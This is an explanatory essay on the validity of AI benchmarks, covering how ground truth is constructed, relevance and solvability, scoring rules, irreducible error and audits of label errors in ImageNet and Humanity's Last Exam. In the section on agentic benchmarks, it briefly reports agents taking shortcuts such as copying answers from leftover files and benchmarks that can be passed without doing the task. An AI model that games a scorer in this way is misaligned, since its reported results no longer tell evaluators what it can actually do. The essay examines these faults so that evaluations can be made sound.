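# Validity of benchmarks when ground truth is unstable or depends on institutions

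## What a benchmark score measures and where its answers come from

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It consists of a task, such as naming the digit in a small picture, and a collection of test items, each with a label, the answer the test's makers recorded as correct. Together, the labels are the benchmark's ground truth. A scoring rule compares a system's outputs with the labels, and there is usually a public ranking of systems by score. Researchers use scores to choose between systems and to argue that a field is progressing, and some now use them to draw conclusions about the world, such as how predictable people's lives are. All of these uses depend on the labels. Some labels are wrong, some are disputed among experts, some are out of date, and some record what a court or a hospital decided.

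DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, made it the norm to score systems on data their builders have not seen. By the 1980s, speech and language research had a bad reputation with its funders. John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, had chaired the committee whose 1966 report ended US government funding for machine translation, and in a 1969 letter he accused speech-recognition researchers of selling glamour. According to *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's (2010) obituary of a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, Charles Wayne started a new DARPA speech programme in 1986 and gave every participating group the same training and test material and the same automatic measure of success. At first this was mainly meant to reassure sceptics, and many researchers complained that the constant testing was like being sent back to kindergarten. But it gave funders a record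 of slow, steady progress, and speech and language researchers came to take the method for granted.

### Empirical and expected error

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, is about as simple as benchmarks get. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Datasets*, describe its making. It holds 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, in the handwriting of US Census Bureau employees and high-school students. In February 1999 its ranking, which one of its creators kept on a personal website, listed an early neural network called LeNet-5 at 0.8% test error, or about 80 wrong digits out of 10,000. That figure is the network's empirical error, the average loss on the test items:

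$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the system, $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label and $n$ is the number of test items. The loss $\ell$ is 0 if the system's answer matches the label and 1 if it does not. Someone who wants to use the network cares more about its expected error, the average loss over the whole population of images and labels from which the test items came:

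$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),\,Y)\big]$$

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for inferring a system's expected error from its error on a test set. The system must be independent of the test data, so it must not have been trained on them. The test items must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. If a system makes 80 errors on 10,000 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.008\times 0.992/10{,}000}$, about 0.0009, and the 95% confidence interval for the expected error is roughly 0.6% to 1.0%.

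MNIST meets these conditions only roughly. About 2,500 people wrote the digits in all 70,000 images, and one person's digits resemble each other, so the uncertainty about new writers is larger than calculated. Researchers have also been tuning their methods against the same test images for over two decades. Weaker versions of the conditions can still support an error estimate, but with wider bounds.

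None of the three conditions requires the labels to be correct. If the person who labelled the images had mistaken every 1 with a long upstroke for a 7, the empirical error would still converge to the expected error as the test set grew, but the expected error would be the rate at which the system disagrees with that person's labels.

### From a score to a conclusion

Going beyond expected error takes further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka take their account of these from educational and psychological testing, above all from the testing theorist Michael Kane, and compress it into a formula:

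$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I$$

The measurement $M(F)$ is the scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a list of stated assumptions, and $I$ is the conclusion that someone wants to draw. On this argument-based account, validity is a property of the conclusion and comes in degrees. The rival correspondence account treats validity as a property of the test, which is valid if, for instance, the trait of interest causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two views are compatible, since the correspondence account defines validity and the argument-based account describes how to establish it.

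The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. We can reasonably infer that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but inferring that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a much bigger leap.

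The procedure is to state the intended conclusion, write down conditions under which it would follow, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Kane compares the inferences in such an argument to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can bring down the whole argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka identify five such inferences. Suppose a postal service is considering using LeNet-5 to read the postcodes on envelopes.

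*Generalization* is the inference already described, from 0.8% on the test images to about 0.8% on fresh digits by the same sort of writers.

*Extrapolation* applies the score to other benchmarks for the same job. It requires performance to hold up across related tasks and data, and scores under one measure to be informative about scores under another. The US Postal Service once released its own set of 9,298 digits, which is much harder than MNIST and includes some digits that people cannot read at all. The 0.8% error rate will therefore not carry over, though the order of the systems might. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, by following the original recipe, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore limit the conclusion about ImageNet to rankings and exclude absolute error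 rates. Even rankings can mislead when the benchmarks differ more. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recount that support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, matched neural networks on digit benchmarks in the 1990s. This was one reason interest in neural networks dwindled until they did clearly better on ImageNet.

*Conceptualization* is the step from benchmarks to the task as people ordinarily understand it, here reading handwritten digits. The learning problem must describe that task, the data must represent its classes, and the scoring rule must reflect what it means to do the task well. The evidence for this step is mostly argument. MNIST digits come singly, scaled and centred, whereas a sorting machine must first find the code on the envelope and separate its digits. The makers of MNIST also shrank the images from 128 × 128 pixels to 28 × 28 because of the limits of 1990s computers,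 and Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, point out that classifiers built for the small images cannot handle the originals. The scoring rule also fits the task poorly, because it counts single digits, while a letter is misdirected if any digit of its code is wrong. With five digits and independent errors, an error rate of 0.8% per digit becomes $1-0.992^5$, or about 3.9%, per envelope.

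A claim about *predictability* concerns the phenomenon itself and says that no system could do much better. Benchmark scores support such a claim only if the models are varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best model to approach the best possible predictor. The inputs must also contain the relevant information. This second condition concerns solvability, which is whether a system has enough information to determine the scored answer. If every digit-recognition model fails on the same few postal digits and people cannot read them either, that is fair evidence that the pixels do not determine the answer, but not that the postcode is unknowable, since the sender also wrote the name of the town. Freiesleben and Zezulka work through this inference using the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest in predicting the lives of 15-year-olds in which every submitted model did poorly.

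*Decision* adds a rule for acting on the score. The postal service might let the machine sort any letter that it reads with high confidence and pass the rest to a clerk. Such a rule has to reflect the actual costs and benefits, be fair across groups and have no bad effects on the wider system. The error rate could average 0.8% but be far higher for people whose hands shake, and their mail would go missing more often. The benchmark's relevance, meaning whether doing well on it bears on the decision at all, is separate from whether the score is sound. Freiesleben and Zezulka insist that a good interpretation of a score does not by itself justify using it, and that rejecting a use, as when a postal service declines to buy the machine, does not refute the score.

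### How people make ground truth

People in remote sensing have used the term "ground truth" since the 1960s. One definition there is information measured directly at ground level, as opposed to information interpreted from images taken at a distance. In machine learning, the term covers whatever answers the developers treat as true. Högberg and colleagues argue that people construct these answers in every case. Somebody decides what to observe and when, which features to record, which labels are available and who assigns them. Different decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. They describe four ways in which a ground truth is made.

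Human choices can affect even direct measurements by instruments, which seem the least open to them. In one catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars, a crater counted as fresh only if the compilers had one image of the spot without it and a later image with it. A recent crater with no earlier image of its spot would have counted as not fresh.

When the task needs skill, developers rely on experts' interpretation, as when radiologists mark tumours on scans. Radiologists disagree with one another, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on a second reading. Information can also be lost when experts' answers are put into a dataset. For example, a popular dataset of mushroom descriptions takes its labels from a field guide, but its maker grouped mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, so users of the data can no longer tell them apart.

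To label ImageNet, about 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries judged whether a picture showed a given thing, and the makers kept the pictures on which enough workers agreed. That filter makes the labels more reliable but probably also makes the pictures less varied than the world is.

Synthetic data come closest to a known truth because the developers supply the answers themselves. Researchers have inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans to test whether programs and people could find them. The researchers know exactly where each nodule is, but they had to decide what a nodule looks like.

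Högberg and colleagues use a terrain map of Mars as an example. A team built a model to classify the surface at candidate landing sites for the European ExoMars rover. The model reached 74% accuracy with 14 types of terrain, and 92% when the same pixels were assigned to 5 coarser classes. Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can call either ground truth the right one without knowing what the map is for. Mission planners would have to say which distinctions matter for the rover and how much error they can tolerate.

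The original report, *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE* (Barrett, Balme and colleagues, 2020), gives the two figures as 74.15% and 92.33% mean intersection over union, a stricter measure than plain accuracy. For each class, this measure divides the number of pixels that both the model and the human labellers put in that class by the number that either of them put there, and the results are averaged over the classes. Högberg and colleagues write of a newly trained classifier, but Barrett and colleagues report both figures for the final run of the model, with similar classes grouped for the second. If so, the model did not improve between 74% and 92%. Most of its confusions were between neighbouring types, such as smoother and rougher bedrock, which shade into each other on the ground, and grouping the types removed those confusions. The team's check of sample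 locations showed a similar rise, from 53% correct pixel by pixel to 72% when they judged the landscape as a whole and 88% when they also combined the classes.

The Mars case also shows that the four sources overlap. Högberg and colleagues classify it as direct measurement, but its ground truth came from people drawing outlines on pictures taken from orbit, so the labels do not count as ground truth under the remote-sensing definition.

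Högberg and colleagues answer four objections. The first is that existing datasets are simply the best available representations of natural facts. They reply that other choices would have led to other datasets, and that ignoring this makes better ones harder to imagine. The second is that experts are oracles or neutral sensors, which is hard to reconcile with radiologists contradicting themselves. The third is that more data, or more kinds of data, would solve the problem. They say more data may well improve a model across settings, but someone still has to choose what to collect and what to call it. The fourth is that documenting all these choices is too much work. They agree that it takes work but think it is necessary. They would also like developers to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results on each.

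The reply about more data seems right. As the mathematics above shows, a larger test set brings the empirical error closer to the expected error but does not correct the labels. The reply to the first objection is weaker than it looks. A dataset could have been built differently, but that does not make the alternatives equally good, and once the classes are fixed, a label can still be plainly mistaken. *Groundwork for AI* (Jaton, 2023) describes a case that supports both sides. Between 2016 and 2020, a consortium built a reference dataset of neoantigens, protein fragments specific to a patient's tumour that immune cells might attack. Ideas about how to measure whether a fragment provokes an immune response changed during the project, and the labels ended up open to challenge. The field still adopted them, at least for a time, because a lot of effort had gone into them and researchers needed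 a reference. Need and organisation therefore helped decide what counted as true, but critics could challenge the labels only because a label could be wrong about the biology.

### Wrong, disputed, out of date, or made by an institution

Bad labels differ in how they should be fixed, so knowing that people construct every ground truth is not enough to decide what to do about a particular bad label. The envelopes include an example of nearly every kind of bad label.

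A label is wrong when a definite answer exists and the label doesn't match it, for example when the sender of a letter wrote a 7 and a clerk typed a 1. A second, more careful reading will usually catch this kind of error.

A label is disputed when competent people look carefully at the same item and still disagree. For example, half the clerks reading a handwritten digit might see a 4 and the other half a 9. The person who wrote it could in principle settle the question. But when readers disagree about whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral in tone, there may be nobody to ask, and hiring more readers only gives a better estimate of how many hold each view.

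A label is out of date if it was correct when recorded but the world has since changed. For example, a street's recorded postal code becomes outdated when the postal service redraws its districts and gives the street a new code. This can happen without any clerk making a mistake or disagreeing with another.

Other labels are institutional facts, which an institution creates. The correct postcode of a house is whatever the postal service has assigned, and inspecting the house would not reveal it. Institutional facts differ from official records used as proxy labels for something else. A scan marked "delivered" is a proxy label for the letter reaching its addressee, but the letter may be on a neighbour's doormat. In criminal justice, a conviction is an institutional fact, while an arrest is a proxy label when someone uses it as a sign of an offence.

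One label can belong under several of these headings. The dataset merges mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. Some of the unknown ones were presumably safe to eat, so "poisonous" is wrong for them. Mycologists may since have determined whether others are edible, which would make the field guide out of date. Because the categories are merged, the dataset alone doesn't show which labels to check.

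## Relevance and solvability as tests of a benchmark

A benchmark can be useful despite a few bad labels, or have perfect labels and still be irrelevant to what someone wants to decide. Relevance and solvability help to tell these cases apart. A benchmark is relevant if doing well on it bears on the claim or decision at hand. It is solvable if the information given to a system is enough to determine the scored answer, or at least to predict it well. Both are matters of degree. Relevance depends on how the benchmark is used, so it can differ between buyers. Solvability depends on the inputs, so a missing document can reduce it.

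Neither criterion implies the other. Reading whole postcodes from photographs of legible envelopes is solvable, and it is relevant to the postal service's purchase of a sorting machine. Predicting from the same photographs which letters will arrive late is also relevant, but it is not solvable, because a photograph contains almost no information about snow or staff shortages. Naming the colour of the envelope is solvable but irrelevant, and guessing the sender's birthday is neither solvable nor relevant. A low score on legible postcodes therefore indicates that a system reads badly, but a low score on predicting late letters may be as good as any system could achieve.

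Relevance has long been a criterion for benchmarks. *Database Benchmarks* (2017) cites a 1993 list by Gray, which requires a good benchmark to cover the aspects of performance that appeal to the largest number of potential users. Solvability appears more in practical guidance. *Task Criteria*, a guide by the company Abundant AI to writing tasks for coding agents, requires each task to be realistic and solvable, with solvable meaning that it contains all the information needed to solve it. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), a proposal for benchmarks of scientific discovery, has two similar screening rules. An identifiable party should be willing to invest resources in solving the problem, and other people should be able to inspect and challenge the outcome independently.

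### Does the task represent the construct?

Gray's wording suits a benchmark with many users, but someone making a particular decision needs a narrower definition. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scores 26 benchmarks for reliability, which it defines as the ability to inform real decisions in a stated context and for a stated time. It also points out a conflict between users. Researchers may improve their models faster if they can download a benchmark, but keeping it private helps it stay useful as a test for longer.

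To be relevant, a benchmark's tasks must represent the construct, the thing one wants to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how benchmark makers handle this, starting with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them further to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. They recorded each benchmark's intended construct, tasks and scoring method.

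About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only constructed ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Benchmarks also chose items for convenience, with 12.3% taking all their items from readily available datasets and a further 27.0% taking some. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on AIME is poor evidence about problems with harder arithmetic.

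Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its construct, though the benchmarks in the other articles may still be relevant. The coding was also fairly rough. Two reviewers coded each of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to show that complete real-world tasks are rare, but not to make the percentages accurate to a decimal place. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of 46 criteria for judging benchmarks, includes an easy partial remedy, which is for the makers to describe how people should and should not interpret the score.

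### Does the scoring rule weight errors as the user would?

A realistic task can still mislead if the scoring rule weighs errors differently from the people affected by them. The software engineering researcher Sim, in *Benchmarking*, defines performance as fitness for purpose. Suppose a hospital tests two systems on 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour. System A misses 30 tumours and raises 10 false alarms, so it makes 40 errors and scores 96%. System B misses 5 tumours and raises 75 false alarms, so it makes 80 errors and scores 92%. If a missed tumour does as much harm as 20 false alarms, A's errors do as much harm as 610 false alarms, and B's as much as 175. Accuracy therefore ranks the two systems in the wrong order for this hospital, even though every label is correct.

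Exact matching, which gives credit only for the recorded answer, was the most common scoring method in the review by Bean and colleagues. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used it at least in part, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Researchers can check a scoring rule by scoring the same work by a second method. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in its *Research Update* (2025). Agents wrote code to resolve real software issues, and the researchers ran it against the tests from a human developer's solution, which the agents had not seen. The researchers then picked one attempt per task at random and judged it as a whole by hand. Where the two judgements differ, the automatic score is measuring something other than what a maintainer wants.

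A general benchmark is unlikely to cover the requirements of government offices by chance. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) derives criteria for agent benchmarks from research on public administration. The tasks should be realistic, depend on one another as the steps of an office's work do, and either occur in the public sector or fall under the same requirements. The benchmark should also report what the agent costs to run and how fairly it treats different groups.

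The mix of tasks in a benchmark should be realistic, as should each task. Discretionary decisions take up only a small part of an official's time. Studies of failed government systems, including the Dutch benefits case and Michigan's MIDAS, often attribute the failures to too much emphasis on the decision and too little on the steps before and after it. A benchmark made up only of decisions would also neglect those steps.

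Rystrøm and colleagues gathered about 1,300 papers and had a language model classify them, after tuning its instructions against 54 papers that team members had labelled by hand. No benchmark met all the criteria. Cost figures appeared in 20.7% of papers and fairness measures in 1.9%. One paper had both, and 77.6% had neither. Only eight benchmarks that followed a process were specific to the public sector.

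The team argues that labelling errors do not threaten the main finding, because the model generally gave more positive labels than the human labellers did. This was true for whether a benchmark follows a process, where the model labelled 27% of papers positive and people labelled 9%. But the model gave fewer positive labels for public-sector relevance, at 15% against 23.5%, so the count of eight may be too low. The main finding is safer, because a benchmark has to report both cost and fairness to meet all the criteria, and the model's labels matched the human ones well on those two.

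The paper also states that over 80% of benchmarks report only exact-match accuracy, which does not fit the 40.7% that Bean and colleagues found. A benchmark that fails these criteria can still be useful to a government office. Rystrøm and colleagues accept that tests of general office skills, such as producing text in a required format, measure abilities that officials need. Such tests do not show whether an agent will treat claimants fairly or cost too much.

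### Three questions about solvability

Solvability involves three questions that are easy to run together.

*Does a correct answer exist?* If a toddler scribbles on an envelope with no digit in mind, no reading of the scribble is correct.

An item is solvable if its inputs determine the correct answer. The digit that half the clerks read as a 4 and half as a 9 has a correct answer, but the pixels are not enough to determine it.

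A benchmark needs a scorer that recognises correct answers. A system that answers "seven" has read the digit correctly, but a scorer that accepts only the character 7 will mark it wrong.

Each question needs its own check. To test whether the inputs are enough, the makers can give a competent person exactly what the system gets. The makers' own knowledge of the answer doesn't show that the inputs are enough. In some tasks, *Apodex Discovery* withholds a known outcome from the system. An answer therefore exists, but the evidence available to the system might still have fit several others.

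A benchmark's makers can test its scorer by running a known good solution through it. In the forum discussion *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a commenter who looked into the coding benchmark ProgramBench reported that the scorer ignored 79 tests for one task, about 10% of the total, apparently because the reference solution failed them. Ignoring those tests was sensible, but if the reference solution fails a tenth of the tests, good solutions written differently may well fail some of the others.

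### Task validity and outcome validity

The last of these problems is especially common with agents, because an agent's output may be a changed database or a few hundred lines of code, and there are many ways to get those right. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, offer an Agentic Benchmark Checklist built around two conditions:

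$$\text{target capability}\iff\text{task success}\iff\text{positive result}$$

The left-hand link is task validity, which means that an agent should be able to solve the task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark targets. The right-hand link is outcome validity, which means that the scorer should report success if and only if the agent succeeded.

Outcome validity requires the scorer to accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones. Task validity requires that the agent have the inputs and tools it needs, since even a capable agent will fail if a website blocks its requests. Task validity also rules out shortcuts, which are a problem of relevance rather than solvability. An agent that copies the answer from a leftover file has solved the task, but its score is no longer evidence of the capability being tested.

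Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The table lists some of the errors as of 2025, including results that the team took from earlier studies.

| Benchmark | Fault | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An empty reply passes when the customer's request is impossible | An agent that returns only empty replies scores 38%, and an agent using GPT-4o scores 35% |
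| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | Automatically generated test inputs miss some cases | Scores are 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena, tasks on websites | Faulty text matching accepts wrong answers | Scores are 5.2% too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes for software issues | Tests miss edge cases | Wrong fixes can pass on 5.2% of tasks, and 24% of the top 50 ranking positions are incorrect |

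On SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. Scores can also be too low. An earlier analysis that Zhu and colleagues cite found that unstated assumptions about answer format had lowered scores by 5.3%.

τ-bench deliberately includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, because a good agent should recognise and refuse them. These tasks have a correct answer, which an agent can find by looking up the ticket rules. But the scorer treated silence the same as a justified refusal, so an agent with no knowledge of airline tickets scored higher than a capable one.

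The checklist includes some easy ways to catch such faults. One is to use an automatic solver to show that each task can be done. Another is to look for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing on easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

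*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a design that follows the checklist. People verified a reproduction of each published baseline before it became a task. The agent under test cannot reach the test data, one separate agent computes the scores, and another looks for cheating. The design lacks a baseline from human researchers, which would help show how much a skilled person could achieve with the same material.

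### Irreducible error

Strict task validity assumes that a capable agent will succeed. This is reasonable for fixing software, but even a perfect forecaster using today's measurements would sometimes be wrong about tomorrow's rain. For such tasks, we need to know how well the best possible predictor would do.

Take an outcome $Y$ that is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no), and let $p(x)$ be the probability of a yes among cases with inputs $x$. The best guess is yes if $p(x)$ is above one half and no if it is below. That guess is wrong with probability $p(x)$ or $1-p(x)$, whichever is smaller. The irreducible error is the average of this quantity over all cases:

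$$R^*=\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(p(X),\,1-p(X)\big)\big]$$

Freiesleben and Zezulka call the predictor that reaches this limit the Bayes-optimal model.

Suppose that half the cases have $p=0.7$ and the other half have $p=0.3$. The best predictor says yes to the first half and no to the second, and it is wrong 30% of the time in both. Its accuracy is 70%, and no system with the same inputs can do better on average. Yes and no are equally common overall, so guessing gets 50%. A model with 68% accuracy has therefore gained

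$$\frac{68-50}{70-50}=0.9$$

or 90% of the possible improvement over chance. Someone who took 100% as the ceiling would credit it with only 36%.

A finite test set makes this comparison less precise. With 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval around an observed 68% runs from about 65% to 71%, so the test could not distinguish this model from the best possible one. A model might even score above 70% by chance.

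The error is irreducible only for the given inputs. Suppose a new input splits the cases with $p=0.7$ into two equal groups, one with $p=1$ and the other with $p=0.4$, and splits the remaining cases in the mirror-image way. The irreducible error falls from 30% to 20%. But if the new input splits the $p=0.7$ cases into equal groups with $p=0.9$ and $p=0.5$, and the rest in the mirror-image way, the irreducible error is still 30%, because the new input never changes the best guess. A doctor might badly want to know whether a patient's risk is 90% or 50%, but knowing this would not raise the maximum accuracy.

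In practice nobody observes $p$, because each case usually has only one outcome. Researchers therefore still argue over how much of the error in predicting people's lives is irreducible.

### ImageNet

ImageNet, the benchmark of labelled photographs, is fairly relevant to the claim that image classification in general has improved. Its makers drew most of its 1,000 classes at random from a database of more than 5,000. But they also added 90 breeds of dog to make the task harder, so an ImageNet score gives more weight to distinguishing dog breeds than most users would.

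The larger problem is that each image has only one label. As Freiesleben and Zezulka report, a 2020 study by Shankar and colleagues estimated that about 20% of the images have several plausible labels. A photograph of a dog on a street may show a schnauzer, a mailbox and a street sign. The picture is enough to identify all three, but not to determine which one the benchmark recorded. If 20% of the images had two equally likely labels and the rest were clear, the best possible accuracy with one guess per image would be $0.8+0.2\times0.5$, or 90%.

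The ImageNet Challenge dealt with this by allowing five guesses and counting a prediction as correct if the recorded label was among them. Error rates under this rule, known as top-5, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. With five guesses, a system can name the schnauzer, the mailbox and the sign, which makes the task much more solvable.

The benchmark also becomes less relevant. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider an image labelled "miniature schnauzer". A system that answers miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full credit, while one that answers standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none, although all five of its answers are plausible for a dog sitting on a street. Someone who wanted their photographs sorted would have no reason to prefer the first system on this evidence, even though it scores higher.

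If a benchmark records every label that applies to an image, models get credit for any correct answer but not for wild guesses. When researchers rescored models against several expert labels per image, the gains from one model to the next shrank, though the ranking largely held. Some of the apparent progress on the original labels may therefore have come from models getting better at guessing which of several correct answers the benchmark had recorded.

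### Leaving out the unclear cases

A benchmark's makers can delete unsolvable items instead of repairing them. SWE-bench Verified was made this way. According to the research group Epoch AI, three people assessed each of about 1,600 software issues for the clarity of its description, the quality of its tests and whether it was solvable. This filtering removed over two-thirds of the issues and left 500. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of those 500 still have problems.

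Critics of filtering can object that the deleted cases are the ones that matter most. A system that decides only the claims everyone would agree on is of little use to a benefits office. Suppose 80% of the office's claims are clear and 20% are borderline in the way described above, so the best possible accuracy on the borderline claims is 70%. System A gets 99% of the clear claims and 50% of the borderline ones right, while System B gets 97% and 68%.

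| | Clear claims only | All claims |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 99% | 89.2% |
| System B | 97% | 91.2% |

A looks better after filtering, but B is better on the office's real work because it does nearly as well as possible on the borderline claims, where A does no better than guessing.

The objection to deleting unclear items therefore holds when similar cases will also come up in real use with the same information missing. It is weaker when the benchmark's makers introduced the fault, because working programmers don't have to satisfy a faulty test that exists only in the benchmark. Even then, fixing the test is better than dropping the issue, since complicated issues are probably harder to write good tests for, and dropping them would make the benchmark easier.

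Vague descriptions are a less obvious case. A programmer who gets an unclear bug report can ask its author what they meant. Letting the agent ask a question would make the item solvable and keep this part of the job in the benchmark, whereas deleting the report would remove it. The impossible requests in τ-bench are also worth keeping, as long as the scorer requires the agent to say which rule forbids the change.

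When the outcome is uncertain, the benchmark's makers can keep the item and ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. A common scoring rule is the squared error $(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For cases with $p=0.7$, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21, and a forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0.30. Both forecasts count as "yes" and have the same accuracy, but under squared error the system that correctly estimates the uncertainty scores better.

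Filtering is still reasonable if the conclusion is equally narrow, for example that an agent can fix well-described bugs. The makers should then publish how many items they removed and why, and ideally how systems scored on the removed items that had a usable answer.

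## Wrong labels and whether rankings survive them

Some labels are plainly wrong, such as when a clerk records a sender's 7 as a 1. How much these errors matter depends on how they are spread over the items and on whether the benchmark is used to measure how good a system is or only to tell which of two systems is better.

### Errors that fall at random

Take a yes/no task and a model whose true accuracy, the share of items it really gets right, is $a$. Suppose each label has the same chance $e$ of being flipped, whatever the model answers. The model then earns credit if it is right and the label is correct, which has probability $a(1-e)$. It also earns credit if it is wrong and the label is flipped, which has probability $(1-a)e$, because a yes/no task has only one wrong answer. Its expected score is

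$$m=a(1-e)+(1-a)e=e+(1-2e)\,a$$

When we compare two models, the constant $e$ cancels:

$$m_1-m_2=(1-2e)(a_1-a_2)$$

As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the better model keeps the higher expected score. If a fraction $e=0.10$ of labels is flipped, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% score 82% and 74%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, so the test needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many items, here about 1.6 times, to distinguish the models as reliably. Anyone who knows $e$ can also calculate a model's true accuracy from its score, which for the first model is $(0.82-0.10)/0.80=0.90$.

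If the answers are free text or numbers, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label. A model with true accuracy $a$ then scores about $a(1-e)$, where $e$ is the share of labels that are wrong. Gaps between models shrink to about $1-e$ times their true size, but the ranking stays the same.

### How the worse model can win

All of this assumes that the label errors are unrelated to the models' answers. A test might have 100 yes/no items, 6 of them mislabelled.

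| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 94 correctly labelled items | 91 | 91 |
| Right answers on the 6 mislabelled items | 6 | 2 |
| **Truly right, out of 100** | **97** | **93** |
| Wrong labels reproduced | 0 | 4 |
| **Score, out of 100** | **91** | **95** |

The two models do equally well on the correctly labeled items. On the other six, A loses a point for each right answer, while B gains a point for each wrong label it reproduces. A therefore scores four points lower than B, although it is four points better. If the same share of labels had been flipped at random, the expected scores would have been about 91 for A and 88 for B.

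Someone who knew that exactly six labels were wrong would be suspicious of B, because a perfect model would score only 94. But benchmark makers rarely know how many labels are wrong, and a weaker model that reproduced the same four errors would not look suspicious.

A model can learn a benchmark's wrong labels in several ways. The annotators who labelled the test may also have labelled the model's training data, so that it learns their habits. The test items may have leaked into the training data along with their answers. Or the model may have been trained on the same mistaken textbook that the question writer used.

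### What audits have found

The best-known audit is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, in which Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used predictions from a model that had not trained on the items in question to estimate how often each true class gets each recorded label, for example how often a tiger is labelled a cheetah. From this they calculated an expected number of errors and flagged that many items, starting with those where the model's probability for another class most exceeded its probability for the recorded one. Five paid workers then checked each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers supported the recorded label. On average, 51% of the checked items were errors by this standard.

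The label error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% in QuickDraw (quick sketches). In ImageNet it was about 6%, or 2,916 of 50,000 images. Most workers agreed on a single different label for only 1,428 of those. For the rest, both the original label and the alternative fitted, neither did, or the workers were divided.

Experts also checked a sample of ImageNet images that the method had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which would bring the total close to 20%. Again, most of these images had more than one suitable label. Plain mistakes made up 3.2% of the unflagged sample, so probably around 5% or 6% of ImageNet labels are wrong in the sense used in this section.

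Humanity's Last Exam probably has a higher rate of wrong labels. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 questions meant to be hard even for leading models, so few people are qualified to check any given answer. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading in light of published research. The exam's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

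A published paper that contradicts an answer does not prove the answer wrong, so some of the 29% may be open disputes, which need different treatment from errors. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, later checked a health-related subset and found an error rate of 18%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Those 99 were text-only questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so the figure may not hold for the rest.

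The largest repair so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts judged each question and answer, several leading models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 items unchanged. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections for items that looked repairable, which produced 1,143 revised items. The researchers could not settle the remaining 689. Some of the revised items had errors only in the accompanying explanation, which does not affect scores, so not all 1,143 had wrong labels.

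Researchers were still drawing questions from the exam in September 2026 and reporting errors to its organisers. FutureHouse offers a vetted subset of the exam's chemistry and biology questions.

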